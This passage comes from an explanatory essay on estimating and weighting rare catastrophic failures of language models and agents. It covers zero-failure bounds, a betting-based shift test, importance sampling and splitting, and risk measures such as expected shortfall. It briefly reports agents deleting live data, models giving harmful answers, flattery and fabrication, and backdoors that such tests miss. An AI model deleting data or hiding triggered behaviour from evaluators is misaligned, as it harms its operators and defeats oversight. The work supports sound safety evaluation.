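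In the extreme case, a single condition, such as whether a software supplier has changed a default setting, decides whether the whole month is safe. The month is then one trial however many calls it contains, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance of a disaster in the next month. After 12 clean months, the bound would still be 22%, assuming the months are independent.

The calls also have to resemble the ones the company cares about. In the approval example, an agent that makes many mistakes can still have a clean record if a reviewer catches them. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that the company needs to know how the agent behaves without review, which this record doesn't show.

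Readers often can't work out *n* from published results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or near-zero rates from several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's figure counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. A report on Google's Gemini counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly as *n* in the formula. A 0% reported without a denominator may also be a small rate rounded to zero.

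### Tests that stop when they have seen enough

A company comparing two versions of a model does not have to choose the sample size in advance. It can test until the evidence is strong enough, provided that the statistics allow for repeated looks at the data. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test of this kind, based on betting:

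1. Give the old and new versions the same prompt and score each answer from 0 to 1, for example on how toxic it is. Call the scores *b* and *b*′.
2. Use a small neural network, *φ*, to convert each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. The network has been trained only on earlier prompts, and its training rewards it for giving the old version's scores higher numbers than the new version's.
3. Start with a wealth of 1. After each prompt, multiply it by (1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b*′))/e^*ε*.
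4. Report a change if the wealth ever reaches 20.

If the two versions behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is then at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks.

The tolerance, *ε*, sets how much change the test should ignore. With *ε* at zero, the test looks for any change. Richter and colleagues measure change as the largest gap that any allowed network could produce between the two versions' average values of *φ*. If that gap is no larger than *ε*, dividing by e^*ε* keeps the wealth from growing on average. In one experiment they set *ε* to about 0.0038, the gap between Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and the same model with different sampling settings.

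The test worked well on the changes the researchers tried. They removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original nearly 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. In a comparison of two models' translations, it found a difference in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

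These changes affected many answers, whereas the fleet's update affects one call in a million, so 500 calls have only a 0.05% chance of including a catastrophe. The tolerance is also meant to exclude changes this small. Because *φ* stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the gap between the averages can't exceed the total variation between the versions, which is 0.00000099 for the fleet, and the tolerance of 0.0038 is nearly 4,000 times larger.

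Setting the tolerance to zero doesn't help much. Even a network already able to recognize catastrophes could only slightly less than double the wealth each time one occurred. Four catastrophes would bring the wealth to less than 16, so barring luck on ordinary calls, the test needs at least five. At one a month, that means about five months and $25 million in losses. A real network would probably take longer, since it would need an example of a catastrophe before it could learn to bet on one.

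Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only in response to a particular trigger. They attribute this limitation to treating the problem as a statistical test on samples, so a better network would not remove it.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Researchers can find rare behavior more easily by focusing on a situation where they expect it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally chooses each token randomly, so the same input can produce different outputs. The elicitation probability is the chance that a fixed input produces a given behavior.

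A few samples per prompt are enough to learn what a model usually does. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict from 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and it recommends at least three samples per prompt. But a majority verdict doesn't reveal rare behavior, because a model that complied with a harmful request once in 20 attempts would count as having refused.

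In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled far more. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without adding tricks to get around the models' safeguards, and collected 10,000 answers to each from five safety-trained models. For comparison, they also collected one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

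| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing Llama-3.1-8B with one greedy answer per request would have missed nearly all the requests that could produce harm. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B also had the same greedy score but differed by ten percentage points after repeated sampling, so a small test may not rank models correctly.

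Even rare mistakes by the judge can distort these results. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged as harmful after 10,000 samples, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more reliable than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Still, the percentages after 10,000 samples are less certain than the greedy ones, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges like this are fallible.

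An elicitation probability also applies only to the exact wording of the input. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of almost every request, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewording. Separately, they use extreme value theory to predict the risk from requests that nobody has tested.

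### Importance sampling

Sampling ten thousand answers to every request takes a lot of compute and would still usually miss an event with a probability of 1 in 10 million. Importance sampling needs fewer samples because it draws them from a different model, called the proposal, that produces the event more often. It then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the target model gives answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. With *k* answers sampled from the proposal, the estimate is

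(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

The ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the answer's weight. An answer that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the target has a weight of 1/1,000. On average, the extra appearances and the smaller weights cancel exactly, so the estimate has no systematic error as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can.

Suppose the target has one possible harmful answer, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the proposal gives it 20% of the time. Each harmful sample has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 samples from the proposal, about 100 are harmful. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability, 0.0001. The typical error is about 9%. Sampling from the target itself would take about 1.25 million answers to be that precise, and 500 answers from the target would have only a 5% chance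 of including the harmful one.

Real models can cause harm in many ways, and the proposal won't make them all more common by the same factor. Suppose there are two harmful answers, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000 under the target. The proposal gives A 20% of the time but B only 1 time in 10,000. About 95% of the time, 500 samples will not include B, and the estimate will be around half the true value. In most of the other cases, B appears once, with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is about ten times too high. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but a researcher who runs the method once will usually get a wrong number that looks stable. Importance sampling can still miss harmful events that the proposal rarely produces.

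Angell and colleagues build their proposals by steering the target model. They record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on harmful and harmless examples. They then add the average difference between the two sets to the activations while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they can blend the steered model with the original or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests and use the same proposal for the rest.

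Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for two other kinds of misbehavior, flattering the user and making things up, in response to innocent questions. The comparison can't confirm the method's accuracy for much rarer events, because even an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears on average only once in 10,000 ordinary samples.

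The method did less well in a later comparison by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, which tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and five repetitions. In the three categories of harm they report, its average estimate was off by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14% to 26% for their own method. The experiment was small and the researchers were proposing a competing method, but the results suggest that the saving depends on the request.

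The method requires access to the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training, not the ratios above), so an outside auditor who can only send requests to a commercial model can't use it. It also requires a reliable judge. If the judge misses a certain type of harm, reweighting can't put it back into the estimate. False positives can be just as damaging, since an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would hide a true probability of 1 in a million.

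Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to reach much rarer events by training the proposal. They start with a copy of the target and adjust its weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. Training doesn't need examples of the event, but needs a signal that points toward it. If the event were an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, they suggest the signal could be the probability of a delete command. This signal would also pick up harmless deletions, but those only waste samples. A signal that missed some of the dangerous deletions would be worse, because the proposal might then rarely sample them.

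They tested this on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, mostly with events such as a particular token appearing in a passage of up to 50 tokens. For these events they could calculate accurate reference probabilities down to 1 in a billion. For probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method needed on average less than an 800th of the computation of ordinary sampling, even including training. With only 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, about 95% of estimates were within a factor of 16 of the true probability. This is imprecise but would usually be enough to notice a hundredfold increase like the fleet's.

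### Where low-probability estimation began

Much of this work builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center. Wu and Hilton asked how to estimate the probability of a model's output when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. In their setup, the model always picks the most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input.

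They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model producing a particular target token next. To get reference probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of input. They then chose 256 targets for each pairing of model and input type, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

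Two of the four methods used importance sampling on the inputs. One changed the probability of each input token separately, and the other took a random walk through possible inputs, favoring those that brought the model closer to producing the event. The remaining two methods recorded the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from them, without searching for an input that caused the event. The better of these two split each set of final activations into two parts and assumed the parts were independent. Combining every first part with every second part then turned 65,536 real observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

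Importance sampling performed best, followed by the extrapolation method based on recombined parts. The other extrapolation method, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than always giving the same estimate. Of the two importance sampling methods, changing tokens separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

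Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. An agent that misbehaved only after seeing a secret password would pose a similar problem. The experiments did not test anything close to such an agent, though, and Wu and Hilton note that the behaviors people worry about probably involve long outputs or carrying out a plan in the world.

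### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score that rises as the event gets closer. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are increasing levels of the score, ending at the event itself, then

P(event) = P(reach *L*₁) × P(reach *L*₂ if at *L*₁) × P(reach *L*₃ if at *L*₂) × …

An event with a probability of 1 in a million can be split into six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10 given that the previous one was reached. At each stage, the method discards the samples below the next level, copies the survivors until it has a full set again, and randomly varies the copies without letting them fall below that level. With 1,000 samples per stage, it might need several thousand to several tens of thousands of evaluations, depending on how much the copies must be varied, while ordinary sampling would need millions.

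*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to Wu and Hilton's three small models. It varies the activations just before the output instead of the input text, and scores them by the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens. This avoids searching through text, where importance sampling often found no input that triggered the rarest targets and so estimated their probability as zero. But the method draws activations from a fitted distribution that may not match the model's real one, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any possible input.

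Wu and Hilton graded estimates of small probabilities with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, which is reasonable if missing a danger is worse than overstating it. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before grading them. The adjustment used the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

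If *r* is the true probability and *s* the estimate, Parulekar and Liu's loss is

∫ (*t* − *r*)/(*t* + *δ*)^*α* d*t*, from *r* to *s*.

The small constant *δ* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent *α* controls the balance between errors. At 1.5, the loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor about equally, and at higher values it penalizes underestimates more. The loss is also "proper", meaning that an estimator minimizes its expected loss by reporting its best estimate. Each loss is multiplied by *r*^(*α* − 2) so that events of different rarity can be compared. A tenfold error then gets about the same penalty at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in a billion.

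The best method depended on *α*. When *α* was 1.5, splitting beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When *α* was 2, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. A company worried about a $5 million mistake might reasonably prefer that bias, although too many overestimates would cause false alarms. The rankings are also uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so the estimate used as its true probability has a standard error of nearly 50%.

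Splitting can also give a wrong estimate when a physical system can fail in several distinct ways, because the samples may get trapped near one of them and miss the others (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026, *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*). To prevent this, their method keeps samples in several directions at every stage.

With agents, the hardest part may be finding a score. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent either deletes important data or doesn't, with no obvious measure of progress toward the deletion. The PocketOS deletion had some visible stages, since the agent first found an access token and then used it. The home-directory deletions came from one mistaken variable, and there may have been no earlier sign to base a score on.

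The efficiency of Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method depends heavily on the score used to sort unfinished answers. The method samples from the original model but pauses at intervals, sorts the unfinished answers into groups, and continues more of the ones in rare but promising groups. Each answer carries a probability weight that corrects for this. In a test on toxic stories, where the true probability was about 1 in 80,000, sorting the unfinished stories by their toxicity so far was less efficient than ordinary sampling, because toxicity early in a story is a poor predictor of how it will end. Sorting them first by the model's internal activations and later by toxicity was up to about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Even then, the standard deviation of the estimates across runs of 14,336 samples was larger than the probability itself.

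One advantage of Liu and colleagues' method is that researchers can reuse the samples if they later broaden their definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues did this in another toxicity test, their method's error stayed below 15%, while the errors of two importance sampling methods, including Angell and colleagues', rose to around 60%. Those two methods had concentrated on answers that fit the original definition and largely missed the newly included ones. Companies that discover new kinds of catastrophe after a test would face the same problem.

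*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adapts splitting to models whose weights are private by applying it to the prompts, moving in stages toward those that draw more severe responses. The method estimates how common such prompts are in a chosen distribution, so its accuracy for real use depends on how well that distribution represents the prompts users send.

### From single answers to agents

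None of these experiments estimated the probability of a catastrophic action by an agent that takes many steps and uses tools. Richter, Angell, Liu and their colleagues tested single responses. Wu and Hilton, and Parulekar and Liu, tested single tokens. Yang and colleagues cite agents as their motivation but tested short passages of text.

Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, which multiplies the weights from all the turns and uses a simulated user for the other side. They did not test it, and long trajectories make the weights unstable. If each token in a trajectory is 5% more likely under the target than under the proposal, the total weight is about 130 after 100 tokens and more than 10^21 after 1,000. To avoid this, a proposal for an agent would have to stay extremely close to the target at nearly every step and depart from it only where the dangerous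 choice arises.

The closest work on agents is *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026). It assigns probabilities to whole trajectories of tool-using agents and scores each agent by the share of probability on safe trajectories. The score covers only trajectories above a probability cutoff, which the framework adjusts for length because longer trajectories are less probable. A one-in-a-million branch could easily fall below this cutoff. The framework also assumes that a tool always responds the same way to the same calls, which is not true of a live database that other people are changing.

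A developer could use importance sampling more modestly, by recreating one dangerous moment in a sandbox and estimating the probability that the agent's next action is catastrophic. Suppose the agent has just found a token for a live database, and the estimated chance that it deletes the database is 1 in 10,000. If 1 call in 100 puts an agent in that position, this situation alone causes a catastrophe in 1 in a million calls. The developer needs records of real use to estimate the 1-in-100 figure, and has to have thought of the situation beforehand.

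## How much weight should the worst outcomes get?

Suppose careful sampling has given the company an accurate probability for every kind of loss. It still has to decide how much a one-in-a-million loss of $5 million should count when it compares two versions of its agents or considers paying for a safeguard. Banks and insurers usually make this kind of decision with a risk measure, a rule that reduces a loss distribution to a single amount of money. Risk measures differ mainly in how much weight they give to the tail.

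### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a call exceeds with only a stated small probability. At a level *β*, such as 99%,

VaR_*β* = the smallest *x* for which P(loss ≤ *x*) ≥ *β*.

Expected shortfall (ES), also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the worst 1 − *β* of cases:

ES_*β* = 1/(1 − *β*) × ∫ VaR_*u* d*u*, from *β* to 1.

Two loss distributions from the first section both average $10. The exponential one has a 99% VaR of $46 and a 99% ES of $56. For the heavy-tailed one, the figures are $90 and $190. ES therefore separates distributions that have the same mean, and does so more clearly than VaR.

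In the fleet, about 98% of calls cost nothing and nearly all the rest cost $10. The 99th percentile falls among the routine errors both before and after the update, so the 99% VaR is $10 either way, and would be even if a catastrophe cost $5 billion. The 99% ES is the average loss over the worst 1% of calls, which is 10,000 calls a month. Before the update, these include 0.01 catastrophes on average, which adds $5 per call to the $10 for routine errors. After the update, they include one on average, which adds $500. The ES therefore rises from $15 to $510. A fleet that lost $5.20 on every call would have the same mean loss as the updated fleet, but its ES would be $5.20.

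Raising the VaR level would help only if the company chose the level well. At 99.99995%, or 1 call in 2 million, VaR rises from $10 before the update to $5 million after it. If catastrophes then became another hundred times more likely, VaR would stay at $5 million.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define ES slightly differently, as the expected loss given that the loss is at least as large as VaR. They assume a distribution without jumps. The fleet's distribution has a large jump at $10, and their definition would average over every routine error and give only $260. Their main formula doesn't have this problem:

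ES_*β* = the minimum over *t* of *t* + E[max(loss − *t*, 0)]/(1 − *β*).

In one reading, the company sets aside *t* dollars for each call and pays 1/(1 − *β*) dollars, here $100, for each dollar by which the loss exceeds *t*. If it sets aside nothing, the expected cost is 100 × $5.20, or $520. If it sets aside $10, the expected cost is $10 + 100 × $5, or $510, and if it sets aside $20, the expected cost is about $520. The lowest possible expected cost is the ES, and the amount set aside to achieve it is the VaR.

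The formula made ES practical to minimize because it doesn't require knowing VaR first, and an average over recorded or simulated losses can replace the expectation. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that choosing a portfolio then becomes a linear programming problem, which computers solve easily. They also prove that when losses are normally distributed, minimizing VaR, ES or variance gives the same portfolio under mild conditions. The choice of measure matters most when losses are not normal, as with the fleet.

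However, an ES estimate from the sample version of the formula contains no more information about catastrophes than a count of them. In a month without a catastrophe, no loss exceeds $10, so the second term is zero and the estimated ES is $10. Each catastrophe in the log adds $500. After the update, the estimate is $10 in 37% of months, $510 in another 37%, and at least $1,010 in the rest. The company could instead compute ES from a tail fitted to its smaller losses, but the result would then depend on whether the fit holds for losses that nobody has seen.

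### Per call or per month

Both measures also depend on how the company groups its losses, which so far have been counted per call. If the company totals them by month instead, and catastrophes are independent, the 99% VaR rises from about $0.2 million before the update to $20.2 million after it, because more than 1% of months now include four or more catastrophes. The effect of the update is therefore visible in the monthly VaR, though not in the VaR for single calls. The monthly ES rises from $5.2 million to $22.4 million.

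Monthly totals are closer to what the owner cares about but harder to measure. A month of service gives a million observations of single calls but only one monthly total. To estimate the worst 1% of months, the company would need centuries of records or a model of how often catastrophes happen, but it has no such model.

### Adding risks together

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, propose four properties that a risk measure should have, and call a measure coherent if it has all of them. A portfolio that always loses more should have a higher risk. Adding a certain loss of $1 should raise the risk by $1, and doubling every loss should double it. The fourth property, subadditivity, is that the risk of two portfolios together should be no greater than the sum of their separate risks:

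risk(*X* + *Y*) ≤ risk(*X*) + risk(*Y*).

The fleet before the update shows how VaR violates subadditivity. Its chance of at least one catastrophe in a month is 0.995%, which is below 1%, so its monthly 99% VaR is $0 if only catastrophic losses are counted. Two such fleets with independent catastrophes have a 1.98% chance of at least one, so their combined VaR is $5 million. A company with the combined fleet could report $0 instead of $5 million by dividing its agents into two teams and reporting each team's VaR separately.

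ES is coherent, so this trick doesn't work on it. Each fleet has a monthly ES of $5 million, and together they have an ES of $5.1 million, well under the $10 million sum.

Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, objects that subadditivity isn't always desirable, because bank mergers can create extra risk. Similarly, if two companies merge their agent fleets and give all the agents one access token, a single bad call could delete both companies' data. Subadditivity doesn't rule this out, since it only compares the same losses counted together and separately. A manager who takes it to mean that combining systems is always safe would be mistaken.

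The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% ES in its 2016 rules on capital for trading losses. For normally distributed losses the two figures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the change matters mainly for banks whose losses have heavier tails. The rules also require banks to calibrate ES to a period of severe market stress, so that a calm year doesn't produce a low figure.

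This precedent supports measuring the size of losses beyond VaR, but it doesn't carry over easily. Markets have long price records that include several crashes, whereas the fleet's agents may have no recorded catastrophe. The committee's 97.5% level would also be a strange choice for the fleet. Only 2% of calls cause a loss, so the worst 2.5% contains every loss, and the ES at that level is always 40 times the mean.

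### Grading forecasts of expected shortfall

The Basel rules still use VaR for backtesting, which means checking a bank's forecasts against what happened. ES forecasts are harder to grade.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly forecasts can be graded when the score doesn't match the question. In a simulation, a "statistician" who knew how a volatile asset price was generated forecast its true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 compared with 0.97, because absolute error rewards forecasts of the median, which can be far below the mean for a skewed quantity. Similarly, after the fleet's update, predicting a loss of $0 for every call would give an expected absolute error of $5.20, while predicting the true mean would give about $10.19.

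A statistic is elicitable if some score exists whose expected value is lowest only for the correct forecast. Squared error is such a score for the mean, and others exist for the median and for value at risk (VaR). Gneiting proved that none exists for expected shortfall (ES).

*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains that the proof depends on mixing distributions. With the fleet's numbers, it goes like this:

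1. The updated fleet has a 99% ES of $510. A second fleet in which every call costs exactly $510 also has an ES of $510.
2. Suppose a score existed that always favored the correct ES. For both fleets, its expected value would be lowest at $510.
3. Now combine the fleets, with half of all calls coming from each. The expected score is the average of the two earlier ones, so it is still lowest at $510.
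4. But the combined fleet's ES is about $760. Its worst 1% consists of calls that cost $510 plus half as many catastrophes as before, which add $250. The score therefore favors the wrong answer.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that, under mild conditions, a score does exist for VaR and ES together. Other researchers had conjectured that such results were generally impossible. Intuitively, once VaR is known, ES is just an ordinary average of the losses beyond it, and averages are easy to score.

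*Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) explains that traditional backtests try to verify that a model's estimates are correct, while a joint score is suited to comparing two models to see which one made better forecasts.

Even a correct score can favor the worse forecast when there is too little data. Suppose two analysts agree that the fleet's VaR is $10, but one forecasts an ES of $15 and the other $510. The company grades them by the squared distance between each forecast and the formula's value for each call, $10 + 100 × max(loss − $10, 0). The average of these values is the true ES. In any month without a catastrophe, the analyst who forecast $15 gets the better grade. After the update, that forecast is badly wrong, but it still gets the better grade in 37% of months.

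### Spectral measures, entropic risk and hard limits

ES gives every case in the worst 1% the same weight and all other cases no weight. If the update had also doubled the rate of routine errors, from 2% to 4%, the company would have lost another $200,000 a month, and the 99% ES would still have been $510. Using ES means deciding that losses outside the chosen fraction don't matter, and data can't settle whether that fraction should be 1% or 5%, because the choice is a value judgment.

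Spectral risk measures make the transition gradual. They average all the percentiles of the loss distribution, using weights that never fall as losses become more severe:

∫ *φ*(*u*) × VaR_*u* d*u*, from 0 to 1.

The weights *φ* add up to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and weights that are zero below the level *β* and constant above it give ES. With *φ*(*u*) = 100*u*^99, the measure is the expected worst loss in a batch of 100 independent calls. For the fleet, this rises from $14 to $509. The value judgment is now the choice of an entire curve instead of a cutoff, which allows finer distinctions, but few managers could explain why they preferred one curve to another. Fissler and Ziegel's result also covers spectral measures that combine a finite number of ES levels, provided the forecaster also reports the matching VaRs.

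Entropic risk uses the size of a loss to set its weight, and not the loss's rank:

(1/*κ*) × ln E[e^(*κ* × loss)].

The parameter *κ* expresses aversion to risk. Close to zero, it gives the mean, and as it grows, the largest losses dominate. Because the weight increases exponentially, the result is extremely sensitive to *κ*:

| Measure, per call | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
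| Mean loss | $0.25 | $5.20 |
| 99% VaR | $10 | $10 |
| 99% ES | $15 | $510 |
| Expected worst loss in 100 calls | $14 | $509 |
| Entropic risk, *κ* = 1 per $10 million | $0.26 | $6.69 |
| Entropic risk, *κ* = 1 per $1 million | $1.67 | $148 |
| Entropic risk, *κ* = 1 per $100,000 | $3.2 million | $3.6 million |
| Chance of a loss above $1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

At the highest value of *κ*, entropic risk depends so heavily on the size of the catastrophe that making it a hundred times more likely raises the figure by only about 15%. For a heavy-tailed loss with no upper limit, entropic risk is infinite at every positive *κ*, because the exponential weight grows faster than the probabilities shrink. It also isn't coherent, because doubling every loss more than doubles the risk. One practical advantage is that, for independent calls, the monthly figure equals the per-call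 figure times the number of calls, so it doesn't matter whether risk is measured per call or per month.

The company could instead set a hard limit, requiring that the chance of a loss above $1 million stay below 1 in 10 million per call. The fleet meets this limit before the update and exceeds it tenfold afterward. No amount of saved labor can compensate for a violation, which suits people who think some harms are unacceptable. But the limit is the same as requiring the VaR at the corresponding level to be at most $1 million, so, like VaR, it treats a loss of $2 million the same as a loss of $2 billion. It also always allows a loss of $999,999.

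### The case for plain expected loss

All these measures are based on the assumption that the mean gives the tail too little weight. An economist might reasonably disagree, because the mean already counts catastrophes in full. They account for $5 of the updated fleet's mean loss of $5.20 per call. If the probabilities are right and the $5 million figure includes everything that matters, giving catastrophes extra weight means spending more to prevent a dollar of catastrophic loss than a dollar of ordinary loss.

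A company that minimizes ES can spend far more on prevention than it saves on average. Suppose a confirmation step would prevent every catastrophe but add the same cost to every call. Judged by expected loss, the step is worth up to $5 per call, or $5 million a month. A company that minimized the 99% ES per call would pay up to $500 per call, because the step lowers the ES by that much. It could then spend $500 million a month to avoid an average monthly loss of $5 million. If it minimized the ES of monthly totals instead, it would pay up to about $22 per call. That is still more than four times the expected saving, but a cautious owner might choose to pay it.

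One reply is that losses in dollars don't measure what the owner cares about. If the company has $12 million in reserves, three catastrophes in a month would bankrupt it, and after the update the chance of three or more in any month is 8%. Bankruptcy may be much worse for the owner than losing $12 million. But a defender of expected loss can accept this, correct the loss figures to include the harm of bankruptcy, and still take an ordinary average. The defender can do the same for harm to customers or a death.

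Economists call such an average "expected utility". Entropic risk is one version of it, but ES generally isn't. The two fleets each had an ES of $510 but a combined ES of $760. Averaging utilities would instead make the combination exactly as good as each fleet alone. People who find expected utility convincing may see this as a reason not to base decisions on ES, even if it is useful in a report.

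A stronger objection to relying on the mean is that nobody knows the probabilities and harms this well. If the company believes a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 million chance when the chance is really 1 in a million, its estimate of the mean will be 21 times too low. Giving the tail extra weight provides only a crude margin for error, because ES also depends on the estimated probability. With the wrong probability, ES is $15 instead of $510.

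It seems sensible to use expected loss for decisions where the inputs are well known, and to report a tail measure next to it. Two fleets with the same mean loss can expose their owners to very different losses. There is some evidence, for language models, on whether tail measures also lead to better choices in practice.

### Rankings by the average and by the worst 5%

The choice between measuring models by their worst outcomes and by their averages matters more if the two measures rank models differently. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared eleven models on both measures, using 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, on scales from 0 to 1. *SHARP* converted each score *h* to −ln(1 − *h*), so that scores close to 1 count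 for much more, and added up the four results. It then calculated each model's mean risk and its 95% ES, the average risk over the worst 5% of prompts.

| Model | Mean risk | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
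| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

The two rankings are the same except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places, and their tail scores differ by only 8%. Where two models' means are within 10% of each other, their averages over the worst prompts differ by at most about 13%. Abhishek and colleagues emphasize that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure and volatility, but the table shows no tail difference close to that between such models. The safest and riskiest models differ more in the mean (a factor of nearly 14) than in the tail score (a factor of 5).

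The tail scores do add some information. The worst 5% of prompts account for about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total measured risk but only a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. A developer trying to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore benefit from studying those 45 or so prompts, whereas Llama's risk is spread over more of the prompts.

This is weak evidence about catastrophic actions in either direction. The models wrote answers and took no actions, and the worst 5% of a prompt set is far more common than a one-in-a-million call. The severity scale also has a ceiling. When the researchers used an alternative score from 0 to 1, ten of the eleven models had tail averages between 0.96 and 1, too close together to distinguish them well. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the eleven models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first. Abhishek and colleagues recommend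 sorting models into broad tiers, because the differences between neighboring models are often within the margin of error.

### Training agents on their worst attempts

Developers can also give the worst outcomes more weight during training. As the first section described, training with GRPO made agents more harmful in settings where acting without checking usually worked. Dong and colleagues propose an alternative, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), which replaces the average reward with a version of entropic risk.

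The researchers illustrate the difference with two choices. The safe choice always earns 0.6. The risky one earns 1.3 nine times out of ten and −1.5 otherwise, for an average of 1.02. GRPO learned to pick the risky choice, while TAP learned to pick the safe one. When they lowered the risky choice's usual payoff to 0.3, so that it always earned less than the safe one, both methods learned the safe choice.

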